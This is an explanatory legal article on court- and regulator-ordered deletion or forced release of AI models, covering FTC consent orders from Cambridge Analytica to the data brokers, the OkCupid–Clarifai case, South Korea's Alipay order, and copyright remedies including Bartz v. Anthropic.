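# Model deletion and forced release as legal remedies, and what they mean for AI safety

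## What it means to delete or release an AI model

Model deletion is a legal order that makes a company destroy a trained AI model, not just the data used to train it. It is also called algorithmic disgorgement, algorithmic destruction or model destruction. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' personal information to build ad-targeting tools. Other public enforcers and private litigants have since asked for deletion too. Forced release is a legal order that makes a developer give others a model it had kept private. In its strongest form, the developer must publish the model for anyone to download. Some critics of deletion would rather see an unlawfully built model opened to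 the public than destroyed.

Orders to delete or release an AI model both concern a file of numbers, which can be copied as easily as any other file. The effect of either order depends on how that file is made and how many versions of it exist.

### From data to weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For large models, it does this with billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised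 chips. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose.

Training the weights of a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but whoever obtains the finished weights can, as Wilf-Townsend notes, largely reproduce the model's abilities without doing the training. They still need suitable hardware and some skill. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call a model by itself "an inert artifact", because somebody has to build it into larger software before ordinary people can use it. ChatGPT is an example of such software, and the GPT models inside it are the files of weights.

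A hypothetical company sells locks that open when a camera recognises a face. It trained its model on a million photographs, a hundred thousand of which came from a gym chain's membership files without the members' consent. The model turns each photograph into a short list of numbers. Training adjusted the model's weights until it produced similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. When a tenant stands at the door, the lock compares the list for the tenant's face with the one on record. This works even if the tenant was not in any of the training photographs.

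If the company now erases all million photographs, the doors still open. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe weights as static files that don't change between uses unless somebody retrains the model. Erasing the training set does not change them either. The company can go on using, copying, licensing and selling the model, and can use it to help train the next one. The law professor Tiffany Li calls what the erased data leave behind an "algorithmic shadow".

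### Memorisation

Some of the training data can also survive in the weights more or less verbatim. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain this using language models, which generate text piece by piece and assign a probability to every possible next piece. After most openings, many continuations are plausible. A model has memorised a sequence from its training data when training has made that sequence far more probable than the alternatives. Researchers test for memorisation by extraction, which means prompting the model and checking whether it produces the original text.

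How much of a book a model can reproduce varies widely from one book to another. Given a short snippet from the start of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, a 99.2 per cent match by a simple measure of textual similarity. Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, and got new prose about the same hero. Published estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and each applies only to the model, data and extraction method tested.

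Two difficulties for a court follow. A failed extraction proves little, because a different prompt might have succeeded. And nobody can open the file and point to the numbers that hold a given book, since even the people who built the model usually do not know where in the weights a piece of information sits. A company therefore cannot simply snip out the unlawful part, as it could delete rows from a database. (Whether a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it is a separate question, on which a German and an English court have disagreed.)

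Verbatim copying is probably the lesser worry for the gym members, because a face-recognition model outputs lists of numbers, not photographs. Their grievance is that their faces helped build a tool for identifying people. Wilf-Townsend points out that this kind of harm can also affect people whose information was never in the training data, which in the example means anyone who walks past the camera.

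### One model, many files

People say "the model" as if there were one. A working company has a whole family of files, and the lock company might have these:

| Form | What it is | Where the lock company has it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A snapshot of the weights saved during training | Forty snapshots on the training computers |
| Backup | A duplicate kept in case of loss | Nightly copies with a cloud storage firm |
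| Deployed copy | The weights loaded on machines that do the daily work | The company's servers, and those of an airport that bought a licence |
| Compressed version | The weights in a smaller form, for instance with each number rounded, so that cheap hardware can run them | The chips in 5,000 door cameras |
| Fine-tuned model | A copy that somebody has trained further | The airport's version, adapted to travellers in hats and scarves |
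| Merged model | The weights of two or more models combined into one file | An experiment on an engineer's laptop |
| Distilled model | A new model trained on the outputs of the old one | A small model for telephones |

The last four are derivative models, made from another model by compression, fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A distilled model is the hardest of these to call a copy. The telephone model has its own weights and may have a different architecture, and its engineers never needed to use a gym photograph. They showed the old model new pictures and trained the telephone model to give the same answers. Wilf-Townsend cites a related case from face analysis, in which researchers trained a model on synthetic images that came partly from models trained on real ones. Methods for telling whether one model descends from another exist, but according to the *International AI Safety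 Report 2026* researchers are still working on them.

The effect of an order therefore depends largely on how it describes what it covers. The FTC's usual term is "affected work product", which its order against the photo-storage company Everalbum defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data at issue. On a natural reading, that definition also covers the distilled telephone model. For copyright cases, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) considers, as an exceptional measure, destroying a model together with "its derivative artifacts".

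### What the two orders require

An FTC-style deletion order would require the lock company to destroy every file in the table that it controls. This includes the model, even though 900,000 of the photographs were lawful, because the company developed it "in part" from the other 100,000. Deleting the airport's copy would take a further requirement, such as a duty on the company to instruct its customers to delete their copies.

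The gym photographs make this a case of data-based deletion, where the fault lies in how the company built the model. Deletion would be use-based if every person in the training set had consented but the locks kept admitting the wrong people. Writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski credits the scholar Christina Lee with separating these two remedies, which Lee says "happen to share the same mechanics". Data-based deletion is meant to take away what a company gained through wrongdoing, while use-based deletion is meant to take a harmful model out of circulation.

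Forced release would leave the model intact and make the company share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of access that runs from a fully private model, through use in an app or through a programming interface, to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. An order could stop short of open weights and require staged access, under which defined groups, such as university researchers, may use the model while the company keeps the weights. It could also go further and require the company to release the training code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that open-weight is less than open-source, because nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without that code and data. In the gym example, it would be better to keep the data private, because publishing it would put the members' photographs on the internet and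 repeat the original wrong on a larger scale.

Several other measures look like deletion from a distance:

- **Deleting only the data.** The company erases the gym photographs and keeps selling the locks.
- **Switching off the service.** The servers stop answering, but the weights stay on disk. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. As Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts, access returned in stages and was fully back by 1 July. After a real deletion there would have been nothing to switch back on.
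- **Retiring a model.** A developer stops offering an old version for its own commercial reasons and may keep the weights for as long as it likes.
- **Product recall.** This remedy answers a pattern of dangerous defects and needs no proof of wrongdoing. Kaminski, following Lee, describes it as a ladder, from warning labels and minor repairs up to an end to production and refunds. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems. The lock company would have to take back or disable its cameras, but it could still have the master file.
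- **Machine unlearning.** Engineers try to remove the influence of the gym photographs from the weights while keeping the rest of the model in working order.
- **Custody.** The company or a third party keeps the model intact, under guard and out of use.

### Why "disgorgement" is a loose fit

A deletion order is usually either an injunction or a consent order. An injunction is a court's command to do something or to stop doing it. A consent order is a settlement that a regulator or court makes binding, and nearly all the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements. Either may require disgorgement, which means that the wrongdoer gives up the profit from the wrong.

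Regulators like to call deletion "algorithmic disgorgement" because, like disgorgement, it takes away something the company should not have gained. But disgorgement takes only the net profit attributable to the wrong, and it moves that money to somebody else. Deletion takes the whole model, however small the unlawful share of the data, and nobody receives anything, including the gym members in the lock company example.

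Wilf-Townsend notes, however, that if the gym members had won the deletion order in a private lawsuit, the company could pay them not to enforce it, which would give them some of the model's value. A public regulator can hardly sell a lawbreaker permission to continue. Forced release transfers value to the public, including the company's competitors, and the gym members get no more of it than anyone else.

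### The asymmetry between deleting and releasing

Deletion succeeds only if every copy is erased, and a release cannot be reversed once one outsider has downloaded the weights. If a company has *n* copies and independently finds and erases each with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p* to the power *n*. For the 5,000 door cameras, even a 99.9 per cent success rate per copy gives only about a 0.7 per cent chance that all the copies are gone. In practice the erasures are not independent, since a remote update may wipe thousands of copies at once and a dishonest employee may keep one on purpose. Still, an order to erase a model is less likely to succeed the more widely the company has spread it.

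Each download of a released model makes it harder to withdraw, because it becomes more likely that somebody keeps a copy. Websites that host models can take the files down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse. This does not stop a determined person who saved the file or finds it somewhere else. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Safeguards on released weights are also relatively easy to remove, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

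A mistaken deletion order is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken publication order. If a court wrongly orders deletion, the lock company can train a new model on its 900,000 lawful photographs, although this is expensive and the new model will not be identical. Once the weights are published, no later ruling can bring them back. Staged access is easier to reverse than publication because the company still holds the weights and can end the access, although outsiders may by then have distilled a model of their own from the outputs. Custody leaves both deletion and publication possible, which makes it attractive to a judge who is not yet sure.

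An imperfect deletion may still be worth ordering, depending on its purpose. If the order is meant to stop the lock company from profiting from the gym photographs, a forgotten camera in a warehouse hardly matters, because the company can no longer openly sell a product built on what that camera contains. But one forgotten copy that somebody can extract and run defeats an order meant to prevent anyone from obtaining a dangerous capability.

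## What the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered

The FTC included model deletion in at least ten orders between November 2019 and January 2025. Nine were settlements, and the tenth was against Cambridge Analytica, which never answered the complaint. No defendant has made the FTC defend the remedy in court, so the wording of these orders comes mostly from negotiation.

### Cambridge Analytica

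In November 2019, Commissioner Noah Phillips set out the facts of the first case in *Opinion of the Commission*. Cambridge Analytica wanted to sell voter profiles to US political campaigns. Academics had found that the public pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, adapted an app that asked people to fill in a survey and share their Facebook data. He trained an algorithm on their answers and likes until it could score a person's personality from the likes alone. He then ran it on the participants' Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey, and the scores went into a file matched with voter records. The app took data from up to 270,000 participants and from 50 to 65 million of their friends.

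Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app's makers then added a promise that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it downloaded their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles. The FTC treated this false promise as deception.

The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". The company had ten days to do this after the order took effect, and had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement within thirty. It also had to give the FTC the name, address and telephone number of everyone it had shared the data, or anything made from it, with.

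The list of recipients mattered because an earlier deletion had already failed. Facebook had demanded in December 2015 that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates erase the data. Kogan and an affiliate, SCL Elections, certified that they had. Phillips nevertheless found that other people or firms still held the data, or models based on it. By the time of the order, Cambridge Analytica itself had been in bankruptcy for eighteen months. (Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, agreed to destroy their own data and algorithms in separate settlements.)

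Tiffany Li later described the turn to model deletion as one of the FTC's most revolutionary moves on AI. But in the opinion, Phillips mentioned the algorithms in one sentence of the remedy section and gave no separate reason for destroying them.

### Everalbum and the standard clause

Everalbum ran Ever, a free app for storing photos, and sold face-recognition software under the name Paravision. According to the FTC, it misled users about whether they could keep their photos out of face recognition, and let them falsely believe that deactivating their accounts would erase their photos.

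The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which the agency proposed in January 2021 and made final in May, set the form the remedy has mostly kept since. Everalbum had thirty days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had ninety days to destroy any affected work product, as well as the face embeddings (lists of numbers that represent users' faces) of users who had not expressly consented to them.

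The company could keep an embedding if the user consented, but consent did not allow it to keep a model. The FTC's definition of affected work product covered the biometric information of Ever's users in general, including those whom the company had not misled. The company would therefore have had to delete a model built on users' faces even if every one of those users had later agreed to its use.

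Everalbum had to confirm each of the three steps to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or legal obligation required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. In that case, it had to describe the material and name the requirement, then swear to the deletion within thirty days after the requirement ended. FTC staff could also demand records, interview willing employees, and pose as customers.

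The FTC reused this clause, with changes, in later cases. The four orders whose terms are best documented compare as follows:

| Order | Models to destroy | Deadline for models | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Algorithms or equations that came in whole or in part from the Facebook data | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement within 30 days, and a list of everyone who had received the data |
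| Everalbum, 2021 | Models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Ever users' biometric information | 90 days | Sworn statement, and a sworn compliance report after a year |
| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using children's information from the Kurbo programme | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Ring, 2023 | Models or algorithms that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as developed in whole or in part from staff review and annotation of older videos | 90 days, unless "technically infeasible" | Sworn statement, and a sworn explanation from the chief executive for anything kept |

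### Children's data

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the company had collected their personal information without parental permission and kept it indefinitely. The sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13, and hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13. On 3 March 2022, a federal court approved a settlement that included a $1.5 million penalty and required model deletion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, this was the first use of model deletion under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

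*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law-firm newsletter, quotes the deletion clause, which follows Everalbum's almost word for word. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a website that carries lawyers' notes, there was no indication of which algorithms the clause covered, or whether any existed. The order would read the same whether a food and exercise tracker had a model that predicts which children will lose weight or only added up what they eat.

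The FTC used the same wording in June 2023 against Edmodo, an education technology company that it also accused of breaking COPPA.

### Ring's exceptions

Ring, which Amazon bought in February 2018, sells home security cameras. The FTC accused Ring of poor security and of giving employees nearly unlimited access to customers' private videos. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, according to *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for "Egregious Violations of Users' Privacy"* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The FTC announced in its press release that Ring would also have to delete "data, models, and algorithms derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed".

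The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) is narrower than that. It covers only models developed from videos that Ring had collected before March 2018 and that its staff or contractors had both reviewed and annotated. Ring must also have "identified" the models as having that origin, or they must be "reasonably identifiable" as such by Ring. If Ring no longer knew what went into an old model and could not reasonably find out, the order did not cover that model.

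This could reward poor record-keeping. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, predicted instead that a company with poor records would have to delete too much, because the agency was unlikely to be charitable about the gaps. That may be true under the wording of the Everalbum order. Under the wording of the Ring order, the gaps could help the company, although the word "reasonably" means that it could not simply refuse to look.

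Ring could also keep a model if destroying it was "technically infeasible", which the order does not define. Erasing a file from a company's own server is easy, so the exception was presumably meant for harder cases, such as software already running in customers' cameras. To use the exception, Ring's chief executive had to name each model, swear that deleting it was infeasible and give a reasonable explanation. The statement had to be based on the chief executive's own knowledge or on experts the executive reasonably relied on. It went to the FTC, and the clause did not require anyone to publish it.

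### Rite Aid and the data brokers

The FTC charged in its complaint against Rite Aid that the pharmacy chain had used a biased face-recognition system in its shops, and that the system had wrongly identified customers as criminals. Because the case began with what the system did, it is closer to use-based deletion than the earlier cases, although the order still defines the models by the data they were derived from. As Wilf-Townsend quotes it, the 2024 order covered the customers' photos and videos and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

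Rite Aid also had to ask third parties that had received the images to delete them, whereas Cambridge Analytica only had to tell the FTC who had received its data. When a company has shared its data widely, requiring it to contact the recipients may matter more than giving it a shorter deadline to delete its own files, though the recipients may ignore the request.

In 2024 and early 2025, the FTC extended the remedy to companies that sold data. Avast had sold its customers' browsing histories after claiming that its products would block online tracking. It had to pay $16.5 million and delete models, algorithms and software based on the data. X-Mode, a broker of location data, had to destroy "data products", which the FTC defined to include "any model, algorithm or derived data". Two other brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, received orders with similar language on 13 January 2025.

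"Derived data" covers more than models. It includes lists of people a broker has grouped by their movements, which contain no weights but which a buyer can use directly. The FTC's inclusion of such products kept the brokers from arguing that what they sold was not an algorithm.

### Why commissioners wanted models destroyed

Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who had objected to the FTC's previous practice, gave the fullest early defence of model deletion. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021), he approved of making Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called the order "an important course correction" from earlier settlements, which had let companies keep technologies that drew much of their value from "ill-gotten data".

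Chopra also regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice unless the company has broken a more specific rule, such as the children's privacy rule in Kurbo. The main consequence for Everalbum was therefore losing the model. Chopra offered some evidence that companies respond to legal risk, noting that Everalbum had taken greater care with users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had their own laws on biometric data.

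In a 2021 article with two colleagues, which Wilf-Townsend quotes, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter similarly argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from an algorithm built on it. Other companies, facing the threat of losing their algorithms, should conclude that illicit collection is "not worth it". She based the FTC's power to order deletion on its authority to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation.

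Deterrence may justify taking more from a company than it gained. Chopra wanted companies to lose technologies merely "enhanced" by improperly obtained photos, even though the photos supplied only part of the technologies' value. Critics of the "in whole or in part" wording begin their argument with this difference between what a company loses and what it gained.

Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, who advised companies at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warned that one tainted dataset might have trained several models, and that other models might depend on those models' outputs. A company with ninety days or less to comply with a deletion order would need to know in advance how to keep operating. They also noted that the FTC can often get settlement terms that it might not win in court.

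Commissioners from both parties supported the remedy in its first years. Phillips, a Republican, wrote the Cambridge Analytica opinion, and the commissioners voted 5–0 to go forward with the Kurbo complaint. In 2022 the FTC asked for public comment on writing such a remedy into a regulation. In July 2023 Ben Wiseman, an official in the FTC's privacy division, told CyberScoop that model deletion was a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy.

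### Cases in which companies kept their models

The FTC did not always seek deletion when it could have. In September 2019, two months before the Cambridge Analytica order, it settled with Google and YouTube over children's data that they had collected without parental consent. The companies paid a fine and kept their algorithms. Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not take away the value they had gained by training a predictive algorithm on that data. He had also dissented that July, when Facebook settled claims about face recognition and kept the technology.

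The contrast is sharpest in two Amazon cases that the FTC announced on 31 May 2023. In one, Ring had to delete models. In the other, which concerned Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept recordings of children's voices, used them to train speech recognition, and misled parents about deleting them. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and certain voice recordings and location data, and could not train its algorithms on that data.

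The ban applied only to future training. As Wilf-Townsend points out, Amazon did not have to destroy any model it had already built, although some commentators counted Alexa as a deletion case. It could keep a speech recogniser trained on the recordings as long as it did not use the recordings again. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya presented the settlement as a warning to every AI company and wrote that "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law". The remedy was weaker than that language suggests, since Amazon kept the benefit of the training.

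Wilf-Townsend also cites a January 2025 case in which the FTC accused Cognosphere, a video game company, of collecting data unlawfully but appears not to have asked for model deletion. The order in that case came four days after the ones against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla.

The agency gave no general rule for these differences. Wiseman told CyberScoop only that the choice of remedy depended on the facts of the case. In the Amazon cases, the reason may be that a set of models from Ring's early years is easier to give up than the speech recogniser inside a product in millions of homes. If that was the reason, the FTC was considering proportionality, though it did not say so.

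### Whether the companies deleted anything

The best public evidence is the compliance report from Everalbum, which had by then taken the name Paravision. According to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*, the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to release the report without a freedom of information request, and the FTC agreed. By that point, the company had already said it had deleted the data and algorithms.

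In the report, signed by its chief executive under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022, Paravision stated that it had sent the FTC timely statements confirming all three deletions. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020. Paravision also said that the face-recognition technology it was then selling had not been trained on any Ever data, and that the training images came from public datasets, employees who had consented in writing, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area that were contractually required to obtain consent.

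This is good evidence that the company no longer sold a model built on Ever photos, but weaker evidence that it deleted the old files. The report does not name the models, give their number or describe how the company erased them, and the deletion statements are not attached. An outsider cannot compare what existed before and after the order, so the claim of deletion rests on the company's oath.

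The report also shows that Paravision was still in business a year after the final order and described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world. A face-recognition company could evidently replace its training data and stay in business, but a developer of a large language model would find that much harder.

The public record is even thinner for the other companies. They sent their sworn statements to the FTC, which does not routinely publish them. Kurbo may have had no models to destroy, and Ring may have used its exception to keep some of its models. Cambridge Analytica was in bankruptcy when its deadline came, and others held some of the data and models.

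### OkCupid and Clarifai

A 2026 case led to a deletion that the FTC seems not to have ordered. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, was collecting pictures to train its systems. He wrote to Maxwell Krohn, co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai.

OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data, and Clarifai used the photos to train face-recognition models. The companies made no formal agreement, and OkCupid put no limits on how Clarifai could use the material, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid did not tell its users or let them opt out, although its privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing.

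The FTC opened an investigation after a *New York Times* article in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, on 30 March 2026. The settlement bars the companies for twenty years from misrepresenting their data practices. They paid no penalty and, unlike many companies in earlier privacy settlements, did not have to set up a compliance programme. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of any wrongdoing.

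According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models built from the photos and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should never have settled for so little. An FTC spokesman dismissed the issue as "completely baseless".

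Neither Reuters nor The Next Web reports that Clarifai had a legal duty to delete anything. The settlement bound OkCupid and Match Group, and neither outlet mentions a deletion clause in it. FTC orders often also bind people who knowingly act together with the named company, as Everalbum's did, but this could have required Clarifai to delete only if the settlement contained a duty to delete. Clarifai therefore seems to have acted voluntarily, at a time when Democrats were attacking the settlement. Its certificate still provides some assurance, because knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime.

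Clarifai evidently still had the photos to delete after twelve years. The effect of deleting the models is harder to judge, because the company did not answer Reuters when asked how many it had deleted or how long it had used them. A face-recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value by 2026, and the company had already had the chance to sell it, learn from it and use it to build its successors. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but it may still have licensed the models. The Next Web notes that versions of them may survive with licensees or in derived models.

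Deletion in 2026 can still protect OkCupid's users from further use of their photos. But Chopra and Slaughter had said the purpose of the remedy was to take away a company's gains, and deletion comes too late to take away much of Clarifai's.

### A cooler view in 2026

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletion of data and algorithms is among the remedies that "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the remedy "could go by the wayside". In the quoted remark, however, Meador described how people see the remedy and did not say that the FTC would stop using it.

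The OkCupid settlement fits their reading, but there is another possible explanation for why it did not require deletion. OkCupid had given the photos to Clarifai, which owned the models and was not a party to the settlement. The FTC could still have made OkCupid ask Clarifai to delete the photos and models, as it had made Rite Aid ask its own recipients. The settlement was the FTC's first privacy case under its general power over unfair and deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chairman. One settlement and one remark show that the FTC is less willing to use the remedy than it was in 2023, but they do not establish a policy.

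Two weeks later, in the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told the Senate it would act against unlawful conduct on privacy "while promoting data-driven innovation". It also again asked Congress to restore its power to recover money for consumers under a part of the FTC Act that the Supreme Court had read narrowly in 2021. With that power, the FTC could more often take a wrongdoer's profits instead of ordering the model deleted.

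## Which laws let a court or regulator order deletion

Wilf-Townsend found no American statute or regulation specific to model deletion in 2025, so anyone who wants a model destroyed there must rely on a general power to stop or correct a wrong. European and South Korean authorities also rely on general powers. In the United States, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) limits what the FTC can ask a court to order, including when it seeks model deletion. This is the Supreme Court decision that the agency wants Congress to undo.

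Some of these laws allow a deletion order if a company built the model from unlawful data, while others allow one only if the model still contains the data or can reproduce it.

| Law | Who can use it | Necessary link between the model and the data |
|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act, sections 5 and 13(b) | The FTC | The model came from an unfair or deceptive practice |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | The national privacy commission | The model came from unlawfully shared data |
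| US Copyright Act, section 503(b) | Copyright owners | The model is an infringing copy or can reproduce one |
| British and German copyright law | Copyright owners | The model is an infringing copy, or in narrow cases equipment for making one |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | The model contains personal data, at least for an erasure order |

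### The FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices but gives little detail about remedies. To enforce it, the FTC can issue its own order after an administrative case, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. Courts generally uphold such an order if its terms are reasonably related to the violation. The FTC can also ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under section 13(b), in which case the court weighs the interests of the parties and the public. Wilf-Townsend notes that the FTC, unlike a private plaintiff, does not have to prove that it has suffered an injury that money cannot repair.

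In *AMG*, the FTC had won a $1.27 billion judgment against a payday lender. The Supreme Court held that section 13(b) allows injunctions against present and future conduct but not orders to pay back past gains. Wilf-Townsend argues that courts can still order model deletion after this ruling, because deletion takes no money from the defendant and prevents future use of the model.

That is probably right, although FTC officials have made it harder to defend by calling the remedy disgorgement. Suppose the lock company stopped taking photographs from gyms two years ago. It could quote Chopra on forfeiting the fruits of deception and argue that deletion punishes a wrong that is already over. The FTC would then have to show that the order prevents future harm, and could answer that every new lock exploits the gym members' faces again without their consent. That argument would be weaker if the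 company had used the membership files only to forecast demand for locks. The Supreme Court interpreted only section 13(b) in *AMG*, so the decision does not directly limit the FTC's own administrative orders.

No judge has yet had to decide these questions, and a company that fought a deletion order might do better than those that settled. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to overhaul its data security, because the order did not prohibit any specific act. An order to destroy a named model would be much clearer. An order to destroy every model developed "in part" from certain data would be easier to challenge, because the company would have to work out which models those are.

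Texas has asked for deletion in a biometric privacy case against Meta. Wilf-Townsend sees a particular advantage in this remedy for private plaintiffs, because courts are often reluctant to put a dollar value on lost privacy, and people without a recognised injury may be unable to sue in federal court. A request to stop the use of a model concerns future harm, so it can help plaintiffs establish their right to sue even when past losses are uncertain.

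### South Korea's order against Alipay

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered a model destroyed in January 2025. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent data on about 40 million users to Alipay, a Chinese-owned payment company that handled transactions for Apple. Alipay used the data to build a model that scored how likely a customer was to have too little money in their account. Apple used the scores when deciding how to bill for app store purchases. Most of the 40 million had never used Kakao Pay to pay Apple, and they had not consented to the transfer.

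The commission fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (roughly $4 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won (roughly $1.7 million). It ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. Korean law allows the commission to order measures necessary to protect personal information, but does not mention models.

Like the FTC's, the order depended on where the model came from. The commission did not need to prove that the model could reproduce anyone's account records, which credit-scoring models do not normally do. Unlike the FTC in the OkCupid case, the commission directed its order at the company that had received the data and built the model.

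### Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act

A copyright owner who wins an infringement case can ask the court under section 503(b) to destroy infringing copies and "articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". The statute's examples of such articles include printing plates, moulds and film negatives. Section 503(a) lets a court impound the same kinds of object while the case is pending, which could serve as a form of custody for a model.

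A model that has memorised a novel could fall into either category. It is arguably both a copy, because the text can be recovered from it, and something like a printing plate, because it can produce more copies. Wilf-Townsend considers the second reading plausible where a model can generate copyrighted material. The comparison with a printing plate is imperfect because a plate for a pirated novel can only print that novel, while the model can also write software and answer questions about tax.

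Even if a model qualifies, the court does not have to destroy it. The statute says that a court "may" order destruction, and courts apply the usual four-factor test for a permanent injunction:

1. Has the owner suffered an irreparable injury?
2. Would money be inadequate compensation?
3. Does the balance of hardships between the parties favour an injunction?
4. Would an injunction serve the public interest?

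The best-known request came from the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training large language models (LLMs) on its articles and asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times ...". By February 2024, four of the sixteen copyright complaints against developers of generative AI had explicitly asked courts to order models destroyed, according to a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites. No American court appears to have granted such a request.

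### Bartz v. Anthropic

A court can consider destruction only after the copyright owner proves infringement. Developers usually reply that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. This defense shaped the largest settlement so far.

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on authors' books but had infringed their copyrights by keeping pirated copies in a central library. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*.

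Anthropic's copyright settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files and any copies derived from them, but not any model. It must do this within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a duty to preserve the files or copies as evidence. It must then certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025).

One reason is Alsup's ruling on training. Another is that Anthropic certified that it had not used the pirated files in any commercial model, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented the authors. Andrews therefore suggested in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that deleting models might not have been an option in this case. But Mary Rasenberger, who heads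 the Authors Guild, told Andrews that deleting the files would keep Anthropic from using them again by mistake.

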